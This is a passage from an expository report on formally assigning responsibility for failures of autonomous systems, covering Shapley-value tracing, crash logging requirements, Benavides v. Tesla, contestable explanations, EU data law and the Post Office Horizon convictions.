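The axioms also ignore norms, so a finding that reports a Shapley share should put any broken rule beside it.

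### Tracing a failed run back to its source

So far, the agents have been vehicles, factories or people. Baier and colleagues apply the same idea inside a system, where the question is which part of a program or machine led to a failure. They start from a run, a recorded sequence of states that breaks a requirement, and treat each state as a player that chooses what happens next. Their method has five steps:

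1. Choose a set C of states that may behave differently.
2. For every state on the failed run that is not in C, delete every transition except the one the run took. Baier and colleagues call this engraving the run.
3. Leave all the transitions of the states in C, and of states that the run never visited.
4. Check whether the states in C can now choose their transitions so that the system meets the requirement.
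5. Repeat this for the other possible sets C, and calculate each state's Shapley value from the results.

Engraving keeps the analysis close to what happened. Without it, the check would assess who could have caused or prevented failures of this kind in general, which is the forward-looking question.

The answer in step 4 also depends on whether the unvisited states are assumed to help meet the requirement (the optimistic reading) or to work against it (the pessimistic reading). Suppose a delivery robot can leave its depot by the high street, which leads straight to the customer, or by an alley. It takes the alley, gets lost and stops across the pavement. When it got lost, it could instead have called the operator, who might or might not have answered.

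Under the optimistic reading, the operator would have answered. Either a different route or a call would then have prevented the blockage, so the choice of route and the decision to stop each get a share of 1/2. Under the pessimistic reading, calling helps only if the state in which the operator answers is also in C. The choice of route then gets 2/3, the decision to stop gets 1/6, and the operator's response gets 1/6, even though nobody called the operator.

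An engineer may find that last share useful, because it shows that more reliable answering would help prevent a repeat, but including it in a finding about the operator would be unfair. The optimistic reading avoids this problem by giving a share only to states on the failed run, but its numbers contain little information. For requirements that something bad never happens, every state or component with any responsibility gets the same share, which depends only on how many of them there are.

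An investigator usually wants to know how responsible each component is, but a model of a whole system may have millions of states. In 2024, Baier and colleagues grouped states into actors. An actor can be a point in the program, a type of action, or a module such as the braking software. Sometimes two modules can both move in the same state, so the method adds a scheduler to the model to decide which moves first. This splits the shared state into separate states that each belong to one module.

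### How the computation scales

Calculating Shapley values takes longer mainly because the number of groups doubles with each extra agent. Yazdanpanah and colleagues warned in 2021 that such methods are intractable and suggested looking for more compact, rule-based representations of the agents' options. This is less of a problem for accidents involving few agents, since five agents form only 32 groups and ten form 1,024. For a requirement that something bad never happens, checking one group takes time proportional to the number of states and transitions in the model. But 30 agents form more than a billion groups, and a tool that treats every state as an agent soon has too many groups to list.

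Model checking is in PSPACE for the logic in which Mu and Najib express their degrees of responsibility. The memory required grows at most polynomially with the size of the input, but the running time may grow exponentially.

Baier and colleagues (2025) show that the choice between the optimistic and pessimistic readings greatly affects how much computation is needed. The table gives their results for three kinds of requirement.

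| Requirement | Optimistic: does this state have a share? | Optimistic: how large is it? | Pessimistic: does this state have a share? | Pessimistic: how large is it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Something bad never happens | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| Something good happens eventually | Polynomial time | Polynomial time | NP-complete | #P-complete |
| Parity, a more general kind of requirement on what keeps recurring | In NP | In #P | NP-complete | #P-complete |

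A program can quickly check a proposed answer to an NP-complete problem but may need a very long time to find one. Solving a #P-complete problem means counting the answers, in this case the groups in which the state makes the difference, and is generally harder. Baier and colleagues also found a polynomial-time algorithm that identifies the responsible states under the optimistic reading when the requirement is that something good happens again and again, such as a robot returning to its charger.

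Their tool includes a refinement algorithm for models that are too large for the standard methods. It builds up the set of responsible states over several rounds, guided by heuristics. On large models with few responsible states, the algorithm improved performance by several orders of magnitude. There is less reason to expect such a gain when responsibility is spread over much of the model. In a case study, they combined the algorithm with grouping of states to locate an error in a model of a medical laboratory.

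The refinement algorithm finds which states have a share of the responsibility but does not calculate how large each share is. That is enough for an engineer who has to find and repair a fault. An investigator who needs to divide a cost can use the algorithm to shorten the list of suspects, then calculate shares for the few parties that remain.

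## Recording the evidence that a finding needs

Dividing responsibility for a crash requires a record of it, but engineers have to choose what to record before they know what the crash will be. In 2022, Yazdanpanah and colleagues rejected storing everything as inefficient and argued that formal methods can identify the minimal features a system must record for each form of responsibility. They cite their 2021 analysis, which gives conditions for each form that are specific enough to work out a list of fields to record, though it doesn't provide one.

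### What each form adds to the log

Backward-looking responsibility depends on which actions were available to each agent and what those actions would have led to. The log therefore has to show when an action became unavailable, for example because a link dropped or a brake failed. The effects of actions belong mostly in the model, but they depend on facts such as speed and road grip, which the log must record. The log must also go back far enough to include the last moment at which anyone could have prevented the harm. An act can be safe when an agent performs it and still make a later failure inevitable, as Yazdanpanah and colleagues point out, so a recorder that keeps only the last few seconds may miss that moment. Forward-looking responsibility requires the same information about available actions in real time.

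To support a finding of blameworthiness, the log also has to show what each agent could observe and when. It should record separately when each message was sent, received and displayed, because an operator cannot act on an alert hidden behind another window. The 2022 paper counts communication among an agent's options, so the log should also show which communication links were working, even if nobody used them.

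Accountability requires a record of who assigned the task, who accepted it, the deadline and the conditions. For green's delivery, the record must include the time the shop finished loading. These entries are usually stored in a dispatcher's system rather than in the vehicle, so the investigator has to reconcile the dispatcher's clock with the vehicle's.

A finding of sanctionability needs a record of the norms in force at that place and time, their ranking, and the version of them stored in the vehicle. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) contrasts a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because it has determined that this is the best way to avoid an accident. Both cars leave the same speed trace, so the log must also contain the limit the car was using and any reason it had for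 exceeding it. The paper adds that German law at the time did not permit speeding even in a life-threatening situation, so a tool that applied another country's exemption to a German log would wrongly excuse the second car.

### The smallest log for the two-vehicle crash

The claim about minimal features needs a definition before anyone can test it. Let ℓ(h) be the log that a history h leaves behind, and F(h) the finding that the history deserves. The log is sufficient if

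ℓ(h) = ℓ(h′) implies F(h) = F(h′)

for every pair of histories that the model allows. In other words, two histories that leave the same log must deserve the same finding. A sufficient log is minimal if removing any field makes it insufficient.

In the five-state model of the intersection, both vehicles are responsible in every history that ends in a crash. The minimal log for responsibility therefore has a single field, which records whether there was a crash. It does not need to record that red went forward, because red could have ruled out a crash by stopping, so a crash implies that red did not stop.

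The log is this short because the model assumes that brakes always work. If brakes can fail, the log must also record the condition of each vehicle's brakes, since a vehicle that could not stop is not individually responsible.

The extra evidence needed to find a vehicle blameworthy depends on whether the specification tests know-how or foresight. If it tests know-how, red's view of blue does not matter, because stopping is safe either way. A brake warning might matter, because a vehicle that cannot rule out brake failure does not know that stopping will work. If the specification tests foresight, the log must include red's prediction of what blue would do.

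| Field | Responsibility | Blameworthiness: know-how | Blameworthiness: foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there was a crash | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| Whether each vehicle's brakes worked | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| What each vehicle's self-check reported about its brakes | — | ✓ | — |
| What each vehicle predicted the other would do, and when | — | — | ✓ |

So the claim holds here, but only once someone has specified the model, the outcome and the definition. For the vehicle at the icy fork in fog, the know-how finding would also depend on what its sensors showed about the ice. A real recorder has to work for crashes that nobody has modelled. A designer can get closer to that by running the tool on many scenarios, deleting one field at a time, and keeping every field whose deletion changes at least one finding.

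A minimal log also leaves no way to discover that the model is wrong. A record of red's brake command is redundant in the five-state model, but after a real crash it could show that red commanded full braking and kept moving, which would mean the brakes had failed when the model assumed they were working. It therefore seems worth recording some redundant fields, starting with the commands that each vehicle gave.

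### What existing recorders capture

Most modern cars have an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. The US rule, Part 563 of the federal vehicle regulations, does not require manufacturers to fit a recorder, but it specifies what data one must store if fitted. The required data include speed, throttle, whether the brake was on, seat-belt use and airbag deployment. A 2024 amendment extends the period covered before a crash from five seconds to 20. At the intersection, such a recorder would show that neither vehicle braked, but the required data would not include what either vehicle had detected or whether a person or software was in control.

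UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, requires a data storage system that records when the automated driving was switched on or off, when it asked the driver to take over, and when it began an emergency manoeuvre. These records help establish whether the driver or the system was responsible for driving, but they do not include what the sensors detected. The timestamps need to be accurate only to within a second, in which a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres. Each recorder has to preserve the order of its own events, but comparing two vehicles' records may not show which vehicle moved first.

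*The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), by the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka, proposes a device that comes closer to recording the evidence needed to judge blameworthiness. Like an aircraft's flight recorder, it would continuously store a robot's sensor data and relevant internal states so that investigators could work out why the robot made a decision. But a box inside a delivery robot could not record the operator's workload or the repair rota, so an investigator with only the box would know far more about the robot than about the people around it.

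IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, grades transparency from level 0 to level 5, with separate grades for users, the public, certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. A buyer can put a level for investigators into a contract and test for it. But the levels do not correspond to the four forms of responsibility, so the buyer still has to check that the log can support each finding the tool will make.

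Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to spotting risks, monitoring the system after sale and monitoring its operation. The article lists minimum fields, such as the times of use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers, the organisations that use the system, unless other law provides otherwise. Cars mostly fall outside these articles because the EU regulates them through separate vehicle-approval law.

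None of these articles requires a provider to log which alternatives were available. A hospital system could comply by recording its own outputs and still leave no evidence of whether a clinician could override them. The six-month minimum is also short for a dispute over an injury. In the best-documented American case about a driver-assistance system, the family sued almost two years after the crash.

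### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. He said he was using Autopilot, a driver-assistance feature that controls speed and steering. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he bent down to look for a dropped phone and drove through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. According to the district court in *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, the car hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which then struck Naibel Benavides Leon and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and Angulo was severely injured.

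The most important record was a "collision snapshot", which contained what the car's cameras had detected before the crash. According to *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, a Washington Post report by Thadani and Siddiqui, the car uploaded the snapshot to Tesla's servers right after the crash, and Tesla's system confirmed receipt. The car then marked its own copy for deletion, which was standard practice. An engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably deleted the central copy as well. Yet Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along.

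About two months after the crash, a Florida Highway Patrol investigator took two of the car's computers to a Tesla service centre. One was the Autopilot control unit, which still held the snapshot. A technician copied some data to a thumb drive and told him it was corrupted. For years the plaintiffs asked Tesla for the snapshot without success. An order from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) gives Tesla's account of how its staff can find a snapshot, using the ID of either the car's Autopilot computer or the trip.

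In 2024, the plaintiffs recovered the computers from the Highway Patrol. Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to see what it held. The plaintiffs' consultant, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected because doing so could destroy evidence. An expert witness explained that powering up the unit starts automatic processes, which can include software updates. After the two sides agreed on terms, the hacker searched a forensic copy instead. Within minutes he found the data marked for deletion and the confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. The jury saw an annotated video he made from the data.

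In the video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and, in a later frame, a pedestrian about 116 feet away. It plans a path straight through the parked truck. Tesla's lawyer told the jury that the video showed McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. The plaintiffs' lawyer said it showed the car had failed to warn him that the road was ending. Both lawyers can be right, because a finding that one agent could have prevented an outcome does not absolve the other.

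A rough calculation shows what evidence is needed to decide whether the car itself could have stopped. At a steady 62 miles an hour, or 91 feet a second, the car was about 1.9 seconds from the vehicle when it first detected it, and 1.3 seconds from the pedestrian when it detected them. Hard braking at 0.8 g takes about 160 feet from that speed. If the detected vehicle was the one it hit, braking immediately on the first detection might just have avoided the collision, but braking only after detecting the pedestrian would have been too late. This assumes that the software could apply the brakes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), in a brief supporting Tesla, says that McGee was pressing the accelerator and had overridden the car's driver-assistance features. A tool that reasons about responsibility would therefore need the pedal data and the rules for overriding as much as the video.

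Hoodline's *Miami judge tells Tesla to pay up in 243 million Autopilot crash* (2026) reports that in August 2025 the jury assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share is about $43 million. It also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing the company's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. If McGee and Tesla could each have prevented the crash alone, a Shapley division would give them half each, so the jury's split must reflect something besides the power to prevent the crash.

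Much of the case against Tesla concerned decisions made before the car was on the road. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) identifies two main theories of defective design: Tesla did not restrict Autopilot to the roads it was designed for, and it did too little to keep drivers attentive. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replies that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash, and that Florida law judges a design by the state of the art when the product was made. No vehicle recorder could settle this dispute about which actions the manufacturer had available, because the evidence is in design documents and in what competitors were selling.

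The same is true of what McGee believed about Autopilot. According to Curley (2026), in *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, the plaintiffs argue on appeal that he was misled about how safe it was. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that the pre-trial opinion mentioned a 2016 commercial in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. To assess what a driver knew, an investigator may need the advertising and the manual as well as the log.

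Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data intentionally, but she ordered it to pay the plaintiffs' costs of retrieving them. Tesla called the dispute over the data irrelevant and asked her to enter judgment in its favour, order a new trial or amend the judgment. She upheld the verdict in February 2026. The case is now before the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict* (Curley, 2026) reports that Tesla urged that court in November 2026 to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect in the car, caused the collision.

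### What a learned component "knew"

The snapshot shows that the car detected a pedestrian, but it is harder to say whether the car knew that someone was standing there. Fisher and colleagues describe agents that engineers build from explicit goals, beliefs and intentions. The log of such an agent can store the belief "pedestrian ahead" directly. A neural network, which learns from examples, has no such explicit belief to log. It turns camera images into numbers that another part of the software acts on.

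Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.4 that a shape is a pedestrian, and the planning software ignores anything below 0.5. The vehicle then has information about a possible pedestrian but does not act on it. Logging the probability and the threshold would let an investigator ask why someone set the threshold at 0.5, whereas a log of only confirmed detections would make it look as if the network had detected nothing.

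For a strategic logic, the modeller can give "knew" a testable meaning by treating two situations as indistinguishable to the vehicle if the network passes the same output to the planner in both. An investigator can check this by replaying the stored images through the same version of the network, then altering them, for instance by removing the pedestrian, and comparing the outputs. The log must therefore record the raw images and the exact software version. A manufacturer that updates its vehicles every few weeks has to archive every version so that the replay uses the network that was in the car.

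A drawback of this meaning is that poor detection reduces the vehicle's share of the blame, as worn brakes do. The worse a network is at detecting pedestrians, the more situations it cannot tell apart, and the easier it is to find that the vehicle did not know a pedestrian was there. The tool should therefore report what the sensors captured separately from what the network detected. If the pedestrian is plain in the image but missing from the network's output, the vehicle lacked knowledge, and the inquiry moves to whoever trained and approved the network.

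### Privacy and trade secrecy

Images that would settle a question about knowledge also show passers-by who never agreed to appear in them. To protect privacy, the EU's 2019 vehicle safety regulation forbids event data recorders to store anything that identifies the vehicle or its owner, and lets national authorities use the data only for accident research and analysis. A court therefore needs evidence of which car the recorder came from to attribute the data to one of two cars.

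Privacy can also affect the accident itself. Yazdanpanah and colleagues observe that an autonomous vehicle may follow its owner's instruction to keep its plans private, which could deprive other vehicles of the information they need to avoid a collision. If blue never received red's plan, the log should show whether red withheld it or the link failed. The finding about blue's knowledge is the same in both cases, but red could have helped only in the first.

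The deletion test for a minimal log is also useful here. If removing cabin audio changes no finding in any scenario, the designer has a good reason not to record it. Bulky or sensitive data that do affect findings, such as camera images, can stay in a short rolling buffer that the vehicle overwrites unless there is a collision or a near miss. Near misses are included because a pedestrian who falls over a stationary robot may not trigger a collision sensor.

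Concerns about trade secrecy are harder to address by recording less, because the data a manufacturer most wants to protect may be the data that a finding about its product requires. In the Florida case, Tesla's liability was in question, but Tesla also controlled the server copy, the software needed to read it and the service centre that examined the hardware. The plaintiffs got the snapshot because the Highway Patrol had kept the computers for five years and someone outside the company knew how to read them. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access and that he could not extract the data from a similar crash today.

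A buyer or regulator could reduce this dependence by requiring the vehicle to send a sealed copy of the record to an independent custodian straight after a crash. The custodian could keep it encrypted until a court or investigator authorised access. A cheaper measure is to send only a hash, a short code computed from the file. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the code to check whether the file has changed, and the hash reveals practically nothing about the contents. But a deleted file cannot be recovered from its hash, so a hash would have helped to prove that Tesla's snapshot existed, but the plaintiffs would still have had to find a copy.

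## Explaining a finding and letting people contest it

The people named in a finding may disagree with it even when the log is complete. Contestability means that an affected person can, in practice, challenge a finding and have it changed. To do that, the person has to see which part of the finding is wrong, and several parts can be wrong independently.

Suppose a remote operator supervises a delivery robot as it crosses a side road. The robot does not detect a cyclist. An alarm sounds in the control room, and 2.1 seconds later the robot and the cyclist collide. A stop command would have taken 0.4 seconds to reach the robot, which needs another 0.5 seconds to stop. The tool starts the history at the alarm and reports "operator could have prevented the collision". It gives the operator half the responsibility and the robot's software the other half, because the software could also have stopped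 the robot without a command.

| What the person disputes | What the tool must show | What a successful challenge changes |
|---|---|---|
| The recorded facts | The log entries it used, where each came from, known clock errors | The tool reruns the same model on corrected facts |
| The list of available actions | What each party could do at each moment, and what that would have led to | The model, so earlier findings from it need another check |
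| The norm | Its wording, the version in force, exceptions and ranking | Any finding that relies on the norm, but not who was able to act |
| The definition of responsibility | The definition in plain words, and where the history starts | What the finding means, in this case and in others |
| The rule behind the number | The rule, the list of parties and the value of each group | The shares, but not who could have prevented the collision |

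The operator says that the alarm left too little time. The link and the brakes would have used 0.9 of the 2.1 seconds, leaving 1.2 seconds to notice the alarm, understand it and press the button. In the company's drills, no operator did this in less than 1.8 seconds. The operator is therefore challenging the list of actions, because the model made "stop" available from the instant the alarm sounded. Once the modeller removes "stop" from the first 1.8 seconds, nothing the operator could do after the alarm prevents the collision. This reverses the finding, and the operator's share falls from 1/2 to 0 while the software's rises to 1.

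Challenging a different part might have achieved nothing. If the operator had shown only that the alarm reached the screen 0.6 seconds late, the finding would have stood, because the operator in the model could still have reacted instantly. A handbook rule to check the video before stopping a robot in a road might spare the operator a penalty, but it would not affect the finding about ability. Replacing the Shapley value with Chockler and Halpern's rule would have raised the operator's number from 1/2 to 1.

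The company could respond by starting the history before the alarm, when the operator also had a stop button. Pressing it a minute earlier, even for no reason, would have prevented the collision. Only a test of whether the operator could have foreseen the collision would then clear them, and only if nothing before the alarm suggested danger. Neither party should therefore be able to choose the definition or the starting point after the accident.

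### Explanations drawn from the model

The tool can explain a finding of "could have prevented" by printing a strategy that would have worked. Here it might print "press stop 0.0 seconds after the alarm", and an operator who knows no logic can see what is wrong with that. A finding that someone could not have prevented the outcome is harder to explain, because it covers every strategy the person had. Baier and colleagues list ways a verification tool can support such general claims, including a deductive proof or a part of the model that is enough to establish the claim. Few of the people affected could check either without help.

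A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different to avoid the failure. Some of the methods that Baier and colleagues survey search for the successful run closest to the failed one, using a measure of distance between runs. Another, delta debugging, tests subsets of the differences between a failed run and a successful one to find a small difference that changes the outcome. The choice of distance affects how useful the explanation is. If distance is the number of changed actions, pressing stop immediately and pressing it after 1.2 seconds are equally close to what happened. The tool should print the latest moment when pressing stop would have prevented the failure, so that the operator has a specific figure to dispute.

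A contrastive explanation answers the question "why this rather than that?" For example, the operator might ask why the finding names them rather than the repair contractor. The tool can then leave out most of the model and report only the relevant difference, which is that the operator could send a command after the alarm and the contractor could not. The person asking should choose the comparison, because a company could pick one that makes the operator look worse.

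A sensitivity report shows which assumptions would reverse the finding, and by how much they would have to change. Let r be the operator's reaction time, ℓ the link delay, b the braking time and T the time from alarm to collision. The operator could have prevented the collision if

r + ℓ + b ≤ T

With ℓ = 0.4, b = 0.5 and T = 2.1, the finding holds for any r up to 1.2 seconds. The original model had r = 0, an assumption that is hard to defend once it is written down. The report should also vary assumptions together, because changing one at a time can miss a reversal. The finding stands if r is 1.0, and it stands if r is 0 and the alarm came 0.3 seconds later than the log shows. If r is 1.0 and the alarm came that much later, the left side is 1.9 and the right side is 1.8, so the finding is reversed.

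### Arguments that attack one another

Sensitivity reports work well for numbers, but many disputes consist of claims and replies. Computational argumentation represents these as a graph in which some arguments attack others, following Phan Minh Dung's *On the Acceptability of Arguments* (1995). Suppose the operator's case goes like this:

- A: The operator could have prevented the collision, because "stop" was available.
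- B: The alarm left 1.2 seconds and people need at least 1.8. B attacks A.
- C: The video showed the cyclist eight seconds before the alarm, so the operator did not have to wait for it. C attacks B.
- D: During those eight seconds, the operator's screen showed another robot. D attacks C.

The program first accepts every argument that nothing attacks, which here is D. It then rejects whatever an accepted argument attacks, so it rejects C. B now has no attacker left, so the program accepts B and rejects A. If the company later shows that the screen log's clock was wrong by ten seconds, that argument attacks D and every result in the chain reverses, so the program accepts A. If instead two witnesses contradict each other about the screen and nothing else settles it, this method accepts neither account and leaves A undecided, which the tool should report as a result.

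The graph shows a person which argument to attack and records why a finding changed. People still have to decide whether 1.8 seconds is a good estimate and whether C is really an objection to B.

Benzmüller and Lomfeld (2020), in *Reasonable Machines*, want autonomous systems to justify their own actions with arguments that the public can criticise. They propose a separate layer of symbolic reasoning that searches for legal and moral reasons for an opaque system's decisions. They accept reasons constructed after the fact because societies already judge people by whether their stated reasons meet shared standards, whatever first moved them to act. Such reasons seem acceptable for judging whether a manoeuvre was lawful, but they are not acceptable as evidence of what a vehicle knew, because a plausible reason constructed afterwards may have had no influence on what the vehicle did. An explanation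 of the tool's own finding avoids this problem if the tool takes it from the calculation that produced the finding.

### Whether explanations help people find errors

There seems to be no published experiment in which people used explanations to contest a finding about responsibility. The closest evidence concerns other kinds of advice from software, and it is mixed.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. Some saw how the model worked and others saw only its predictions. Those who saw how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output. But seeing how a model worked made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to deal with.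 An operator who receives the whole formal model might have the same trouble.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) had a more encouraging result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. How much they relied on bad advice depended on how hard the task and the explanation were and how much money was at stake. Explanations helped when checking them took much less effort than solving the maze. A printed strategy for preventing a collision, unlike a proof that no strategy existed, is a bit like a marked route through a maze, since a reader can follow it step by step.

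In *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to judge loan decisions. Explanations made people feel better informed, and a way to contest the decision made them consider the procedure fairer. The study measured opinions, so it doesn't show whether anyone would appeal or win. A company could exploit this result by offering an appeal that makes the procedure look fair but almost never succeeds. A buyer who wants to know whether contestability works should count the challenges and how many changed a finding.

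### Rights under EU law

*Legal Provocations for HCI* (Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree, 2022) describes the duties that the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act places on organisations that build, sell or use a system. These include testing, technical documentation and design for human oversight. The final Act added a right to an explanation in Article 86, under which a deployer must explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of the decision if the affected person asks. The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

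Article 86 of the EU AI Act may not apply to many findings about responsibility. It covers systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, except those for critical infrastructure. The list includes software that helps a court apply the law to facts and software that evaluates workers, so the operator might have a claim if the company used the tool in a disciplinary case. It does not include an insurer's use of the tool to settle a claim for a damaged bicycle. Developers could also argue that a program applying fixed rules is not an AI system under the Act. Even where the article applies, it gives a right to an explanation but not to a new decision.

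The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) goes further in one respect. Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where it allows such a decision under a contract or with the person's consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score is such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a tool's output assigning the operator half the responsibility could be a decision if the insurer almost always pays according to the tool's shares. A company also cannot avoid Article 22 merely by having an employee approve every output. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's deactivation of several drivers' accounts as solely automated because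 the human involvement was little more than symbolic.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how different data would have changed the result. The sensitivity report above would be a good start on this kind of counterfactual explanation. If the company claims trade secrecy, it has to give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person can see.

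Neither right helps much when a judge or investigator uses a finding as one piece of evidence among several, because the decision is not solely automated. The GDPR protects only people, so a repair contractor that trades as a company cannot use Article 22. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with looser rules, though people can still contest significant decisions made without meaningful human involvement.

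### The Horizon convictions

In the Post Office Horizon case, people could dispute computer evidence in theory but had no means of doing so. From 1999, the Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, who ran its branches, for theft and fraud because its accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing. Many said the computer was wrong. Computer Weekly's *The cause of the Post Office Horizon scandal?* explains that they could not see the system's faults, so they had no evidence to give the court. In a civil case in December 2019, Mr Justice Fraser found that software errors could have caused the apparent shortfalls.

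The Post Office did have such evidence. According to Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law*, it knew of bugs that a branch would not notice and did not disclose them to the people it prosecuted. Solicitors Journal reports more than 700 wrongful convictions. Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate and harmful’ position on Capture appeals* reports that Parliament set out to overturn around 900 by legislation in 2024.

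English law made this worse by presuming that a computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer document to show that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that Parliament repealed the section after a Law Commission recommendation, and that the common law presumption took its place. If a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working. But the other side usually holds the records that would help the defendant show this.

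It is unclear how much of the injustice the presumption caused. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody quoted the presumption in proceedings against a subpostmaster. The ministry blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and says in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* that no change to the presumption would stop a party from misleading a court.

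Section 69 was also a weak safeguard. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted that a store detective who knew how a shop's tills worked could vouch for them. In May 2026 the Post Office was contesting three appeals against convictions based on systems older than Horizon. Those convictions probably date from when section 69 was in force, so if the appeals succeed, they will suggest that it didn't protect people well. A duty to disclose known faults would probably have helped the Horizon defendants more than a general statement that the computer was working.

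### The presumption in 2026

The presumption is still the law in England and Wales. The ministry's call for evidence closed in April 2025, and in September 2026 the ministry still listed its summary of the responses as forthcoming. In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish the presumption. Under her text (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026), a court could admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, nobody could reasonably challenge it, or the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after discussions with the minister. Lord Arbuthnot gathered that the minister preferred to deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules.

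As far as the published record shows, no rule has followed. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *20 March 2026 minutes* (2026) and *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) contain no item on computer evidence. In June, the committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because that is a matter for the common law. The same may well apply to a common law presumption. If so, the rules could make prosecutors disclose fault records and give defendants time to challenge them, but only a court or Parliament could remove the presumption.

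The ministry mainly worries about delay, since so many prosecutions now depend on digital evidence. It has therefore suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, excluding what a device merely records, such as photographs and breathalyser readings. But a responsibility finding can depend on both kinds of evidence. "Operator could have prevented the collision" is clearly software-generated. The time of the alarm looks like a recording, so the prosecution might not have to prove it, although an error in that time can reverse the finding. A log entry such as "cyclist detected" is a neural network's interpretation of an image, and it is hard to see why the law should presume it to be correct.

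Lord Arbuthnot told the House of Lords that, according to a letter from the minister, France requires digital evidence to be shown to be reliable and unaltered, while Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. He added that the criminal courts in those countries had not ground to a halt.

### Deference to a proof

A critic might say that a tool for reasoning about responsibility would make a case like Horizon more likely. Horizon produced accounts, which an accountant could at least question. A finding presented as proved seems to leave nothing to question, and few judges or jurors can read the logic. "Formally verified" also sounds more convincing than "robust", which is how the Post Office described Horizon for two decades.

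The objection is right about how people are likely to react. But a proof is certain only for the model, and the operator disputed the model. The tool can make this harder to overlook by stating the finding as a conditional: "If the operator could react within 1.2 seconds of the alarm, the operator could have prevented the collision." The calculation is the same, but a juror can now see what the company still has to prove.

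It may also matter whether people see the tool's finding before or after forming their own view. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people think before accepting an AI's advice, for example by asking them to decide for themselves first. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply showing an explanation. The participants liked the most effective designs least. Before opening the tool's report, an investigator could likewise write down who seems to have been able to prevent the accident, though busy investigators will probably want to skip this step.

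Someone contesting a finding needs the means to test it as well as a clear explanation. The operator won because the company had run drills and the operator could get the results. A buyer should therefore require the supplier to give the affected person's expert a runnable copy of the model, the log, and a list of the tool's known faults, including those with no obvious connection to the case. The supplier should have to provide these without waiting for a challenge, because the Horizon defendants did not know which faults to ask about. If nobody outside the company can rerun the model with a different assumption, a court would do better to treat the finding as a lead for its own inquiry than as evidence against the operator.

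## Assigning oversight duties that people can carry out

The operator in the robot collision overturned the finding by showing that the alarm came too late for anyone to react. Before any robot crossed a road, the company could have compared the warning time with its drill results and learned that it was giving operators a duty they could not carry out.

Human oversight is a person's assigned duty to watch an autonomous system and intervene when needed. This responsibility is forward-looking, so a responsibility-reasoning tool can check whether the person can carry out the duty when a manager assigns it, before any accident.

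### When an oversight duty is justified

A duty to prevent a particular harm is justified only if the overseer passes three tests:

- Power: the overseer has an action that would prevent the harm whatever the other agents do.
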